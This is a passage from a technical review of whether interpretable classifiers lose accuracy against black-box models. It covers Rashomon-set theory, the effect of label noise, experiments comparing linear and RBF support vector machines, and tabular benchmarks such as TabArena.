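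Some simple classes do approximate complex ones, but the simple models may have to be large. Semenova, Rudin and Parr list a result for functions that are constant on each of N regions, as decision trees are. For suitably smooth targets with d features, the guaranteed error shrinks like N^(−1/d), so halving it takes twice as many regions with one feature but 1,024 times as many with ten. A tree with that many leaves is in a mathematically simple class but is too large for a person to read.

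The theorems define "simpler" by the size or capacity of a class, not by readability. By this definition, a class containing one fixed neural network with a million weights is as simple as a class can be. The argument supports readable models only if H_I consists of models such as short trees or sparse scorecards, and someone shows that these come close to the good complex ones.

### How large is a large Rashomon set?

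Semenova, Rudin and Parr estimated the ratio on 38 data sets. They wanted to cover five methods (logistic regression, single trees, random forests, gradient boosting and support vector machines with an RBF kernel), but that combined class is too complicated to measure, so they instead sampled 250,000 decision trees of depth seven for each split of the data. They counted a tree as good if its training error was within five percentage points of the lowest error any of the five methods reached.

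The ratios they call large were around 10⁻³⁷% or 10⁻³⁸%, and the small ones were 10⁻⁴⁰% or less. All of these ratios are tiny largely because the denominator is so large. A full tree of depth seven has 128 leaves, each of which can predict either class, so each arrangement of questions has 2¹²⁸ possible labellings, most of which give many leaves nonsensical labels. One labelling in 2¹²⁸ is 2.9 × 10⁻³⁷%, so a ratio of 10⁻³⁷% would result if about a third of the arrangements had exactly one good labelling and the rest had none.

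The ratio therefore has no natural scale. Taken at face value, a ratio of 10⁻³⁷% means that a random sample would need about 4.6 × 10³⁹ trees to have a 99% chance of including a good one, and a class of that size is not small. Semenova, Rudin and Parr warn that strongly correlated features or an overly broad class can make the ratio artificially small.

On data sets with large ratios, the training results of the five methods were within about five points of one another, and training and test errors were similarly close. The methods sometimes also performed alike on data sets with small ratios, so similar performance doesn't imply a large ratio. Five points is a loose standard for this debate, because by that standard Breiman's single trees and forests were equally good on breast cancer, although the forests made about half as many errors.

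A practical approach suggested by the experiments is to run several standard methods first and, if they perform similarly, search for a simpler model. If logistic regression does well, the modeller already has a fairly simple model and can then look for a sparser or otherwise more readable one.

### Why noise might favour simple models

In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose that noisy labels explain why many real data sets have large Rashomon sets. The noise can come from clerical errors or from outcomes that are hard to predict, such as whether a released prisoner will reoffend. They cite estimates that 8% to 38.5% of labels in real data sets are noisy.

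If each label flips independently with probability ρ, a classifier with error rate e on the original labels has an expected error rate of ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e. The ranking of classifiers stays the same, but the differences between them shrink by a factor of 1 − 2ρ. With ρ = 0.2, a gap of five points becomes three. Models that were up to 1.7 points worse than the best on the original labels then fall within a one-point tolerance, so more models qualify as nearly optimal.

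Semenova and colleagues describe a path from noise to simpler models in four steps:

1. Noise increases the variance of the loss. With ρ = 0.2, a classifier's error rate rises from 10% to 26%, and the variance from 0.09 to 0.19.
2. Higher variance makes training error a less reliable guide to test error. The main term in their bound grows with the square root of the variance, so it rises by 46% here if the size of the Rashomon set stays the same.
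3. The modeller notices the overfitting through cross-validation, which tests each candidate on held-out data, and switches to a simpler class. In experiments on four data sets, the best tree depth fell as the researchers added noise.
4. A larger share of the simpler class is nearly optimal, so an even simpler good model may exist.

The third step depends on the amount of data. In this example, about 2.1 times as many training cases would offset the increase in variance. Steinwart's consistency theorem implies that a modeller with enough data can keep the RBF kernel however noisy the labels are. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) therefore goes too far in saying that a modeller would still have to simplify because of label noise when the underlying process is complex.

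For the fourth step, Semenova and colleagues prove that the Rashomon ratio is larger for shallower trees under two main assumptions. The first is that, in every leaf of every good tree, correctly classified cases outnumber misclassified ones by at least a fraction θ of the whole data set. The second is that some group of features is too uninformative to produce a good tree. They consider both assumptions typical in practice, but the first fails for deep trees unless θ is very small. A full tree of depth five has 32 leaves, so θ can't exceed about 3%, and at depth seven the limit is 0.8%. The ratios they computed for trees and sparse linear models on 19 data sets also fell as the models grew more complex.

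A larger ratio doesn't mean that the simple class is as accurate as the complex one, because each Rashomon set is defined relative to the best model in its own class. A class of equally mediocre models, for example, has a ratio of 100%. Only the cross-validation in the third step compares the two classes.

The ratio can rise while the Rashomon set shrinks. Semenova and colleagues prove that noise in the features raises the ratio for ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on squared weights, because such noise acts like a stronger penalty. A stronger penalty reduces the volume of the Rashomon set, according to the formula of Semenova, Rudin and Parr, but the ratio rises because the range of allowed weights shrinks by a larger proportion. With one feature whose squared values add up to 1, raising the penalty from 1 to 3 cuts the width of the Rashomon set by 29% and the width of the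 allowed range by 42%.

The evidence for label noise is more direct. In tests on 12 data sets, Semenova and colleagues flipped up to 25% of the labels and recomputed the Rashomon set of sparse depth-four trees. On average, the number of trees in the set rose with noise, and in most data sets the trees' predictions also differed more often. They acknowledge that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments like these and not on tight bounds.

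### How much simpler, and at what cost

Boner, Chen and colleagues, in *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning* (2024), calculated how much label noise should simplify a model. Suppose the model is chosen to minimise its error rate plus λ times a measure of complexity, such as the number of leaves. If each label is flipped with probability ρ, a model with error rate e on the original labels has an expected error of ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e on the noisy ones. Dividing the objective by 1 − 2ρ gives the original problem, up to a constant, with a penalty of λ/(1 − 2ρ). Ustun and Rudin's threshold of one percentage point for keeping a feature therefore rises, measured on the original labels, to 1.7 points when ρ = 0.2 and five points when ρ = 0.4.

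Boner and colleagues also prove that the best model under noise is either as complex and accurate as before, or strictly simpler and strictly less accurate on the original labels. This matters when the noise comes from recording errors. If clerks enter some diagnoses incorrectly, a simple model may match a complex one on the recorded data but predict the actual disease less accurately. When the outcome itself is unpredictable, as with reoffending, there is no cleaner label to predict, so the smaller accuracy gap between simple and complex models is real.

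Rudin's 2025 paper argues that the Rashomon effect makes the trade-off disappear when the data are noisy enough and a simple class of models can approximate the complex one well. She excludes problems such as image recognition, where the input determines the label, and says that many noisy problems need a model slightly more complex than a linear one. The exclusive-or problem fails the second condition because lines don't approximate its curved boundary, so it limits her claim without refuting it. Noise alone doesn't remove the trade-off in that problem. If 20% of the labels are flipped, the best curved boundary has an error rate of 20% and the best line 35%, so the gap shrinks from 25 points to 15.

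Much of the theory is also easiest to apply to classes whose models a computer can list. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) notes that researchers have mainly studied Rashomon sets for finite classes. This focus suits decision trees with yes-or-no features better than kernel classifiers with real-valued weights.

### Finding the simple model

A simple model may exist but be impractical to find. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of rules made of three alternatives, such as "approve if A and B, or C and not D, or E". If a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, no efficient algorithm can always find such a rule, even when one fits the data perfectly. The problem can be solved efficiently if the modeller accepts a longer formula, in which many conditions of the form "u or v or w" must all hold. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are 64,000 such conditions to choose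 from. The larger space makes training easier but the result harder to read, as with a kernel expansion.

This is a worst-case result, and practical search has improved. Finding the best decision tree is also computationally hard in general, but Rudin reports that current methods find accurate sparse trees within seconds or minutes, even on large data sets. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) approximates the whole Rashomon set of sparse trees. There are about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ trees of depth four on 20 features, so checking each one is impractical. The paper's algorithm, PRAXIS, estimates how good a tree could become after each possible question and discards unpromising questions early. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of good trees, and in the paper's tests it usually recovered almost all of them.

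For example, a modeller can search the resulting list for a tree that uses only permitted features. But the list contains trees close to the best tree, so the modeller still has to test on new data whether any of them matches a random forest.

In *The Price of Interpretability*, Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019) measure how much accuracy is lost by using a simpler model on a given data set. They treat a model as something a reader builds in steps, each of which can change one weight in a linear model or add one question to a tree. The fewest steps needed to build a model then equals the number of non-zero weights in a linear model or questions in a tree. The modeller finds the lowest error achievable in one step, two steps and so on, and the resulting curve shows how much accuracy is lost at each level of simplicity.

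Counting steps scores all routes of the same length equally, although some are easier to follow. In an example from Bertsimas and colleagues, a linear model predicts a child's age from standardised height and weight, as 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight, with a mean squared error of 0.25. The empty model has an error of 2.04. Adding height first lowers the error to 1.13, but adding weight first raises it to 4.74, because heavier children are usually older and the negative coefficient on weight makes sense only once height is in the model. Bertsimas and colleagues therefore also score the accuracy of the intermediate models, and may prefer a longer route if its early steps already predict well.

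The trade-off between accuracy and interpretability depends on what counts as a step in building the model, which the modeller must choose. For an RBF classifier, a natural step would be to add one support vector. A model with 20,000 support vectors would then take 20,000 steps, however few features the data had.

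## Experiments that fit linear and kernel classifiers to the same data

In theory, the accuracy gap between linear and kernel classifiers can be almost any size, so only experiments can show how large it is on real data. The most direct experiment is to train both on the same cases and test both on the same held-out cases. If everything else about the training is equal, a difference in accuracy comes from the shapes of decision boundary that each classifier can produce.

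In the classic comparison of this kind, Yuan and colleagues (2012) trained linear and RBF support vector machines on ten data sets. Following Chang and colleagues, they chose C (and, for the RBF machine, the kernel width) by five-fold cross-validation and then retrained on all the training data.

| Data set | Features | Training cases | Linear accuracy (%) | RBF accuracy (%) | Linear minus RBF | Linear training (s) | RBF training (s) |
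|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cod-RNA | 8 | 59,535 | 70.71 | 96.67 | −25.96 | 3.1 | 80.2 |
| ijcnn1 | 22 | 49,990 | 92.21 | 98.69 | −6.48 | 1.7 | 26.8 |
| covtype | 54 | 464,810 | 76.37 | 96.11 | −19.74 | 1.5 | 46,695.8 |
| webspam | 254 | 280,000 | 93.35 | 99.26 | −5.91 | 26.8 | 15,681.8 |
| MNIST38 | 752 | 11,982 | 96.82 | 99.70 | −2.88 | 0.2 | 38.1 |
| real-sim | 20,958 | 57,848 | 97.44 | 97.82 | −0.38 | 0.3 | 938.3 |
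| rcv1 | 47,236 | 20,242 | 96.26 | 96.50 | −0.24 | 0.1 | 108.0 |
| astro-physic | 99,757 | 49,896 | 97.09 | 97.31 | −0.22 | 0.3 | 735.7 |
| yahoo-japan | 832,026 | 140,963 | 92.63 | 93.31 | −0.68 | 3.3 | 20,955.2 |
| news20 | 1,355,191 | 15,997 | 96.95 | 96.90 | +0.05 | 1.2 | 383.2 |

The RBF machine is clearly more accurate on the five data sets with the fewest features. The other five are document collections with a feature for each word, and on these the two machines are within 0.7 points of each other. On news20, the linear machine correctly classifies only two more of the 3,999 test documents than the RBF machine.

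A small gap in percentage points of accuracy can correspond to a large difference in errors. On MNIST38, a set of handwritten 3s and 8s, the linear machine misclassified about 63 of 1,984 test images and the RBF machine misclassified six. The extra training time for a kernel also varies. On yahoo-japan, the kernel machine was 0.68 percentage points more accurate than the linear machine but took almost six hours to train instead of three seconds.

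The number of training cases per feature helps to explain the pattern. Covtype has about 8,600 cases per feature, whereas four of the five large document sets have fewer than one. Cover's count implies that a straight boundary is already very flexible when features outnumber cases, so a curved one can improve little on it. Webspam suggests that the number of features matters more than the subject. Chang and colleagues also describe it as a document set, but it has only 254 features, and the linear machine trails the kernel machine by 5.91 points.

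Having many cases per feature doesn't guarantee an accuracy gap, though. On the census data set a9a, with 32,561 training cases and 123 features, Chang and colleagues measured an accuracy of 84.98% for the linear machine and 85.03% for the RBF machine. This may be because a9a divides attributes such as age into ranges, with a yes-or-no feature for each range. A linear model can then approximate a curve by giving each age range its own weight.

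Chang and colleagues also fitted the degree-2 expansion, which recovered about 86% or 87% of the gap on ijcnn1, webspam and MNIST38, but only 19% on covtype. Most of the gap on the first three datasets therefore comes from fairly simple curvature. With a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero, a degree-2 model for MNIST38 reached 99.50% accuracy using 650 of its 283,881 possible weights. It uses fewer weights than each image has pixels, but a weight on the product of two pixels is still hard to interpret.

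### The cod-RNA gap is mostly an artefact

The largest gap in the table, 26 points on cod-RNA, is unreliable. In 2016, Huang and Lin used the same numbers of training and test cases from that dataset and measured 95.0% for the linear machine and 96.4% for the RBF machine, a gap of 1.4 points. The two RBF results nearly agree, but the linear results differ by 24 points. *Data-Dependent Complexity of First-Order Methods for Support Vector Machines* (2025) supports the higher linear result, reporting 95.11% and 95.32% from two standard programs for training linear machines.

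None of these papers isolates the cause, but a likely one is the constant b, which the 2012 procedure included in the RBF machine and left out of the linear one. Without b, the boundary has to pass through the point where every feature is zero. Yuan and colleagues cite experiments in which leaving out b made little difference on documents, but cod-RNA has only eight features, so that result may not apply to it.

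Suppose a lender uses only income, from 0 to 100,000, and rescales it to run from −1 to +1. A linear model without the constant term b can then put its threshold only at 50,000, whatever weight it learns. Yuan and colleagues left out b and rescaled cod-RNA to the same interval. Huang and Lin also left out b, but they divided each feature by its largest absolute value without shifting it, so a feature that varies little can substitute for b. The 2025 LIBLINEAR result of 95.11% comes from a model that includes b.

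The same concern applies to some of Huang and Lin's other results. On svmguide1, a data set with four features, they measured an accuracy of 78.9% for the linear machine and 96.6% for the RBF machine. Only the RBF machine included a constant term, so the boundary's shape may not account for the whole difference.

The training algorithm also matters. In the 2025 comparison, a linear machine trained with Pegasos, a method that takes many small approximate steps, reached 90.27% on cod-RNA, about five points below the other linear machines. Using it as the linear baseline would have overstated the kernel's advantage.

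### Scaling and tuning

Poor scaling does less harm to a linear classifier than to an RBF one, provided the modeller tunes C. If a lender records income in pounds instead of thousands of pounds, training can divide the weight by 1,000 and leave every score unchanged. But the penalty on large weights depends on the units. Huang and Lin prove that, for a linear classifier, multiplying all features by a number Δ has the same effect as multiplying C by Δ². Dividing every feature by 100 while leaving C at 1 is therefore like training on the original data with C = 0.0001, which makes the penalty 10,000 times as strong.

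In *Appendix of "Linear and Kernel Classification"*, Huang and Lin tested whether rescaling the data affects the accuracy of linear classifiers. On 18 data sets, they trained linear classifiers on the original data, on data with each feature rescaled, and on data with each case rescaled to unit length, varying the regularization parameter C for each version. The best cross-validated accuracy was about the same for all three versions, except on the data set australian, where rescaling each case lowered it significantly.

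A modeller who leaves C at its default can therefore get a poor linear model and overestimate the accuracy gap. Skipping feature scaling can lead to an underestimate, because it can greatly reduce the RBF machine's accuracy, as in the physics example from Hsu and colleagues.

Standard feature scaling can change which model looks better. Huang and Lin rescaled every word feature in rcv1 before training and measured accuracies of 96.1% for the linear classifier and 94.9% for the RBF classifier. Yuan and colleagues had measured 96.26% and 96.50% with the same numbers of training and test documents. Rescaling changes which words dominate the distances between documents, which may explain why the RBF result was 1.6 points lower while the linear result hardly changed.

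### Cheap tests for whether a kernel is needed

Huang and Lin's quick test for whether an RBF machine is worth training compares a linear classifier with a nonlinear one that takes little compute. If the nonlinear classifier is at least two percentage points more accurate, the modeller trains an RBF machine, and otherwise keeps the linear classifier.

They tried two classifiers that need little computation. One uses the degree-2 expansion. The other, which they call MultiLinear, groups the training cases into regions by a standard clustering method and trains a separate linear classifier in each. A new case goes to the classifier for its region. The number of regions is about five times the natural logarithm of the number of training cases, which gives 52 for ijcnn1.

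Huang and Lin tuned each classifier on three quarters of the training data and measured its accuracy on the remaining quarter. Measuring accuracy on the tuning data would have inflated the results, because the best of many settings scores well partly by luck. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the held-out quarter for some of the data sets.

| Data set | Linear | Degree-2 | MultiLinear | RBF |
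|---|---|---|---|---|
| ijcnn1 | 92.4 | 97.5 | 98.3 | 98.6 |
| covtype | 75.7 | 79.9 | 80.9 | 96.1 |
| cod-RNA | 93.2 | 94.8 | 95.0 | 95.9 |
| a9a | 85.1 | 85.3 | 84.7 | 84.9 |
| german.numer | 77.2 | 75.9 | 68.5 | 77.3 |
| madelon | 58.6 | 56.6 | 68.4 | 67.2 |
| madelon, useless features removed | 62.4 | 68.0 | 77.4 | 78.7 |

Of the 15 data sets in the full experiment, eight needed a kernel, six didn't, and Huang and Lin considered cod-RNA borderline. MultiLinear was correct on all 15, counting its borderline result on cod-RNA as correct. They ran the degree-2 test on only 11 data sets, because the other four had too many features, and it was correct on 10.

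The faster classifiers can be useful without matching the RBF machine. On covtype, one recovers only about a fifth of the gap and the other about a quarter, but that is enough to recommend a kernel. MultiLinear took 51 seconds there, including tuning, and the degree-2 model took almost three hours. However, Huang and Lin chose their formula for the number of regions after trying different numbers on the same 15 data sets, so the perfect score may be somewhat optimistic.

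The degree-2 test failed on madelon, an artificial data set in which 96% of the 500 features are irrelevant. Multiplying them together produces many more irrelevant features. Results on madelon also confirm that such features hurt the RBF kernel. When Huang and Lin removed them, the RBF machine's test accuracy rose from 67.7% to 78.3%, while the linear machine's fell from 59.7% to 59.0%. The gap between the two machines more than doubled on the same underlying classification problem.

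### More data sets and other kernels

Li (2016), in *A Comparison Study of Nonlinear Kernels*, compared linear classifiers with classifiers that use several nonlinear kernels on 34 data sets. The RBF kernel classifier was more accurate than the linear one on every data set, by a median of between six and seven percentage points. The difference was 0.4 points on rcv1, 35 on letter recognition (62.4% against 97.6%) and 42 on rotated handwritten digits (48.0% against 89.7%).

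These figures probably overstate the typical gap. Li reports the best test accuracy over all settings, and the search for the RBF machine covered 58 kernel widths in addition to the values of C. Twelve of the 34 data sets are versions of the same collection of handwritten digits, so they aren't independent evidence.

In two samples from covtype, the gap between the linear and kernel classifiers grew with more data. When Li increased the training set from 10,000 to 20,000 cases, the linear machine's accuracy rose from 70.9% to 71.1% and the RBF machine's from 80.1% to 83.8%. This fits the theory that a linear classifier soon reaches the best accuracy a straight boundary allows, while a kernel classifier keeps improving.

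The RBF kernel was often not the most accurate kernel either. The min-max kernel had the highest accuracy on about 40% of the data sets. It takes the smaller and the larger of two cases' values for each feature, then divides the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones. On Splice, it reached 95.2%, against 90.0% for the RBF kernel and 85.1% for the linear machine. Comparing a linear machine with an RBF machine measures the effect of only one kind of curved boundary. It can't show whether either machine is the most accurate model of its type, so it doesn't measure the accuracy gap as defined earlier.

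### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The 2012 and 2016 results no longer show the best accuracy available. *TabPFN-3* (2026) ranks models on up to 300 data sets, and tabular foundation models (large pretrained networks that classify new rows of a table without further training) lead, while the linear model comes last. Kernel methods have also changed. *xRFM* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes a kernel machine that learns which features should matter most for measuring similarity, which addresses a weakness of the plain RBF kernel.

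Kakavand, Strohmeyer and Schlotter (2026), in *Benchmarking Quantum Kernel Support Vector Machines Against Classical Baselines on Tabular Data*, fitted linear and RBF support vector machines to nine small data sets as baselines for quantum kernels. For this comparison, they computed the quantum kernels by simulating quantum circuits on an ordinary computer. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes.

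| Data set | Cases | RBF minus linear (points) |
|---|---|---|
| sonar | 208 | +8.6 |
| ionosphere | 351 | +7.9 |
| haberman | 306 | +4.3 |
| spambase | 4,601 | +1.7 |
| parkinson_489 | 489 | +1.7 |
| banknote | 1,372 | +1.0 |
| breast_cancer | 569 | +0.6 |
| diabetes_pima | 768 | −0.8 |
| heart_disease | 303 | −0.8 |

The gap is under two points on six of the nine data sets. On haberman, even the better machine reached only 54.9%, which is close to guessing. Kakavand and colleagues also report a higher overall average for the linear kernel (83.0%) than for the RBF kernel (82.5%), although the RBF kernel leads on seven data sets. The averages presumably cover a different set of runs.

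Their design probably understates what an RBF machine can do. They reduced every data set to at most 14 features to suit the quantum kernels, and tuned C but left the RBF width at its default. Most of the data sets have only a few hundred cases, so differences of a point or less also mean little.

Other recent results fit the earlier pattern. In *How Ensemble Learning Balances Accuracy and Overfitting* (2025), logistic regression and an RBF kernel classifier both scored between 97.0% and 97.2% on breast cancer data that a linear boundary separates almost perfectly. On text, *So Many Opinions, So Many LLMs* (2026) found that an RBF kernel classifier trained on 20,000 examples nearly matched a linear classifier trained on more examples. This comparison is less controlled than the 2012 one because the training sizes differ.

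*Identification of Violin Reduction via Contour Lines Classification* (2025) recommends a linear kernel for reasons other than accuracy. It is easier to interpret and gives more stable results. With strong regularisation, the study's RBF support vector machine often put every violin in the same class, as expected in theory when C is too small.

A simple nonlinear model can sometimes close a large accuracy gap between linear and kernel classifiers without a black box. *Totally Positive Matrices and the Highest-Order Coefficients of the Characteristic Polynomial* (2026) uses three numbers computed from a matrix to predict whether it is totally positive, a property defined by a set of polynomial inequalities. A linear classifier reached between 80.5% and 87.7% accuracy, depending on the size of the matrix, and an RBF classifier reached about 99%. A single ellipsoid was enough to describe the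 region containing the totally positive matrices, and it needs only nine numbers, three for its centre and six for its shape.

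## Benchmarks across many datasets

To measure the accuracy gap, researchers have to run several interpretable and several black-box models on the same data and compare the best of each group. They also need many data sets, because the accuracy difference between linear and RBF machines ranged from zero to about 40 percentage points.

David Hand argued in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006) that simple classifiers capture most of the attainable accuracy. On ten data sets, he compared linear discriminant analysis, a method from the 1930s, with the best result he could find in the literature. Linear discriminant analysis achieved between 85% and 100% of the best method's improvement over always predicting the largest class.

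Hand's explanation was that a simple model captures the largest effects, and each refinement adds less than the one before. He also argued that small gains often disappear in practice. A bank's future applicants differ from its past ones, some labels are wrong, and the definition of a default is partly arbitrary. These problems can easily outweigh a gain of half a percentage point.

In *Do we Need Hundreds of Classifiers to Solve Real World Classification Problems?*, Fernández-Delgado, Cernadas and colleagues (2014) tested 179 classifiers on 121 data sets. A random forest came first, averaging 94.1% of the best accuracy any classifier reached on each data set. An RBF support vector machine averaged 92.3%, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Wainberg, Alipanahi and Frey (2016) objected that the study had no held-out test set and left out failed runs. The study ranked individual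 methods, so it didn't measure how much accuracy a modeller loses by using the best interpretable model for each data set.

### The gap on 90 data sets

Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2022), in *The Non-linear Nature of the Cost of Comprehensibility*, calculated this loss on 90 two-class data sets from the Penn Machine Learning Benchmark (PMLB), a public collection of real and simulated data.

The interpretable models were decision trees, logistic regression and RIPPER, which learns if-then rules one at a time. Each model could have at most seven leaves, coefficients or rules, following Miller's estimate that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory. The black-box models were random forests, RBF support vector machines and neural networks with one hidden layer.

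They trained each model on 75% of the cases, tuned it by cross-validation on those same cases, and tested it on the other 25%. Their main measure was the F1 score, 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of positive cases a model identifies, FP the number of negative cases it labels positive, and FN the number of positive cases it misses. They expressed the gap between the best black-box score and the best interpretable score as a percentage of the higher score, so scores of 0.90 and 0.81 give a gap of 10%.

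The best black-box model outperformed every interpretable model with at most seven parts on 62 of 90 data sets (69%). On the other 28, one of these interpretable models did as well or better. The gap was small on most data sets, but the black-box model was far better on a few, and the interpretable model was far better on a few others.

Sorted by size, the gaps form an S-shaped curve. Any bell-shaped spread of gaps produces this shape, because most values lie near the middle and few at the ends, though Goethals and colleagues found it somewhat surprising. The more useful finding is that the typical gap is a poor guide to the gap on a particular data set.

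Some of the largest gaps may come from simulated data. PMLB includes parity problems, which extend exclusive-or to five or more features. No linear classifier can solve these, and a decision tree needs 32 leaves for the five-feature version, far above the limit of seven.

Goethals and colleagues also used a regression to test which standard measures of a data set predict the gap. The gap was larger when a flat boundary separated the classes poorly, as the theory implies. It was smaller when more of the information in the features was irrelevant to the class. This kind of noise lowered both groups' scores, but the black-box scores fell more. Semenova and colleagues argue that noise favours simple models, but their argument is mainly about wrong labels, so the RBF kernel's sensitivity to irrelevant features may explain this result better.

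The regression is only suggestive, because it tests many properties on 90 data sets and some could look significant by chance. Goethals and colleagues also advise trying black-box models when noise is high and the data need complex modelling, which conflicts with the regression's finding that more noise went with a smaller gap. Their first recommendation, to start with interpretable models, doesn't depend on the regression. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) gives the same advice and suggests moving from linear to additive to more complex models, measuring the gain in performance along the way.

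### Weak points of the 90-data-set comparison

Goethals and colleagues tuned the models on training data but chose the best model in each group by its test score, which inflates the winning scores. A data set of 400 cases leaves 100 for testing, on which a model with a true accuracy of 85% would usually score between 78% and 92%. If three equally good models had independent errors of this size, the highest score would be about 3.0 points too high on average. With six models, it would be about 4.5 points too high. But models tend to misclassify the same cases, so the actual bias is smaller.

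The bias may not cancel out, because the black-box group can have more candidates than the other group. Goethals and colleagues also trained trees, rule sets and logistic regressions without a size limit, and counted those with more than 50 elements as black boxes. The black-box group could therefore have up to six candidates, compared with three in the other group. If all nine were equally good, a black box would win by chance on two thirds of the data sets, or 60 of 90.

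This is an extreme case, since many data sets are too small to produce such large models. In a separate test of average ranks, all three standard black-box methods ranked significantly above the three interpretable ones. This test compares single methods and doesn't depend on picking winners, so the existence of a gap is more certain than the figure of 68.89%.

A second weakness is that the size limit groups models by length rather than by whether they are linear. An ordinary logistic regression on 24 features has 24 weights, which is too many for the interpretable group and too few for the black-box group, so the comparison excludes it. On german.numer, a credit data set with 24 features, Huang and Lin found a linear machine within 0.1 points of an RBF machine. A full logistic regression on 60 features counts as a black box. If it beats a seven-weight version, the gap comes entirely from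 the size limit, because both models have linear boundaries.

The study also leaves out additive models, which would probably have raised the best interpretable scores, and gradient boosting, which would probably have raised the best black-box scores. Including both could have widened or narrowed the gap.

### Surrogate models

Goethals and colleagues also tested whether a black-box model can help to train a better simple one. They replaced the training labels with the predictions of the best black box, then trained a small interpretable model on them. They scored this surrogate against the true labels of the test cases, which measures its accuracy but not how faithfully it explains the black box. A surrogate could be more accurate than a model trained directly if the black box corrects mislabelled or unusual cases, leaving a cleaner pattern to learn.

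On average, the surrogates were slightly more accurate than the interpretable models trained directly (p = 0.003). The improvement came from the data sets where a black box had performed best. The difference on the others was not significant (p = 0.20).

Relabelling may not account for all of this improvement. The surrogates could use the three original interpretable methods and two more: Trepan, which extracts a tree from another model, and RuleFit, which fits a linear model to automatically generated rules. The result therefore compares the best of five methods with the best of three, again chosen by test score. Isolating the effect of relabelling would require training the same methods on both sets of labels.

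The split between the two groups of data sets has a related problem. If an interpretable model scores low on the test cases by chance, it is more likely to score below the black box, which puts the data set in the first group. A surrogate tested on the same cases would then tend to look better than the interpretable model, even if it were no more accurate in general.

### Additive models and other readable alternatives

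In *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven widely used machine learning models on 20 tabular data sets. They also examined the plots that the models produce to judge how readable they are. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between predictive performance and interpretability for tabular data.

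The study includes 68,500 model runs, or about 245 for each combination of model and data set, so careless tuning is unlikely to explain the result. But the conclusion is based on only 20 data sets. The study found no strict trade-off, which means only that a readable model doesn't always have to be less accurate. Readable models could still be a point or two less accurate on average.

Billa and colleagues tested a wider range of readable models, with 16 methods on 216 data sets from PMLB. They removed the simulated data sets, and tuned and tested each model on separate cases. Only seven of the methods and 79 of the data sets are for classification. The rest are for regression, which means predicting a number.

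Two of the seven classifiers, the explainable boosting machine (EBM) and IGANN, were additive models. EBM builds its curves from many small trees, while IGANN uses neural networks. The others were logistic regression, ordinary decision trees, sparse trees from the optimal search method GOSDT, nearest neighbours, and naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent within each class. EBM had a slight lead and naive Bayes was clearly the worst, but the other five had no stable order. GOSDT's trees were smaller than ordinary ones and about as accurate, but took roughly 100 times as long to train.

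The order was much clearer in regression, where EBM came first and ordinary linear models were near the bottom. One possible reason is that a classifier only has to put a case on the correct side of a threshold. If a borrower's true risk of default is 95%, a model that estimates it at 70% still predicts the right class. However, Billa and colleagues also found no clear order when they compared the classifiers by Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so the threshold can't be the whole explanation.

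They then tried to predict from a data set's properties which of two methods would do better and by how much. This worked for most pairs of regression methods. For classifiers, the predictions were rarely better than always assuming the average difference. The clearest pattern was that logistic regression ranked higher when a single feature separated the classes well.

This seems to contradict Goethals and colleagues, who found several properties associated with the gap. But an association within 90 data sets doesn't guarantee useful predictions for new ones, and Billa and colleagues tested prediction directly. They also left out a measure of how well a flat boundary separates the classes, which was significant in the earlier study. And they compared readable models with one another, which is a different problem from predicting when a black box will be more accurate.

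Billa and colleagues compared seven classifiers that they treat as interpretable, and the best one varied from one data set to the next. This suggests that a modeller who wants an interpretable classifier should try several kinds. The results don't measure the accuracy gap between interpretable and black-box classifiers, because the study included none of the usual black boxes. Billa and colleagues also changed the class proportions between training and test data, a simple version of the drift that concerned Hand. The classifiers' ranks overlapped under these conditions too, but the experiment can't show whether a black box would have lost its advantage.

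### Standings on TabArena

In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) introduced a continually updated benchmark that includes linear, additive and black-box models. They examined 1,053 data sets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51. They rejected duplicates, simulated data, images stored as tables, and sets with fewer than 500 training cases, among others. According to *Position* (2026), 30 of the 51 have two classes, eight have more, and 13 are for regression.

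For most models, TabArena tests the default settings and 200 random alternatives. It evaluates each model on between nine and 30 different test splits per data set, so chance affects the results much less than it would with a single split. It measures error with 1 − AUC for two classes and, for more than two, with log-loss, which heavily penalises confident wrong predictions.

TabArena's main ranking uses Elo ratings, a system from chess. It treats each data set as a series of matches between models and assigns 1,000 points to a random forest with default settings. A model rated D points above another is expected to beat it on a data set with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)). This probability is 64% for a lead of 100 points and 91% for a lead of 400.

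The table shows selected classification results from October 2026. *TabAbax* (2026), a report on a new tabular foundation model, reprints the full list, which has 99 entries because it counts the default, tuned and ensembled versions of a model separately. Improvability is the percentage by which the best method's error on a data set is lower than the model's, averaged over data sets.

| Model | Type | Elo | Average rank | Improvability |
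|---|---|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2 | Tabular foundation model | 1,929 | 7.1 | 4.1% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | Tabular foundation model | 1,845 | 10.0 | 9.2% |
| LightGBM | Gradient boosting | 1,416 | 39.7 | 19.3% |
| xRFM | Kernel machine | 1,322 | 49.4 | 21.3% |
| EBM | Additive model | 1,302 | 51.6 | 22.1% |
| Random forest | Ensemble | 1,185 | 63.9 | 25.0% |
| Logistic regression | Linear | 1,070 | 74.6 | 32.1% |
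| Random forest, default settings | Ensemble | 1,000 | 80.2 | 31.4% |

The foundation models use their default settings, and the other models are tuned and ensembled unless otherwise noted in the table. Logistic regression is near the bottom of the leaderboard, but EBM is well above the tuned random forest and almost level with xRFM, the kernel machine that learns which features matter. The leaderboard doesn't include the plain RBF kernel machine.

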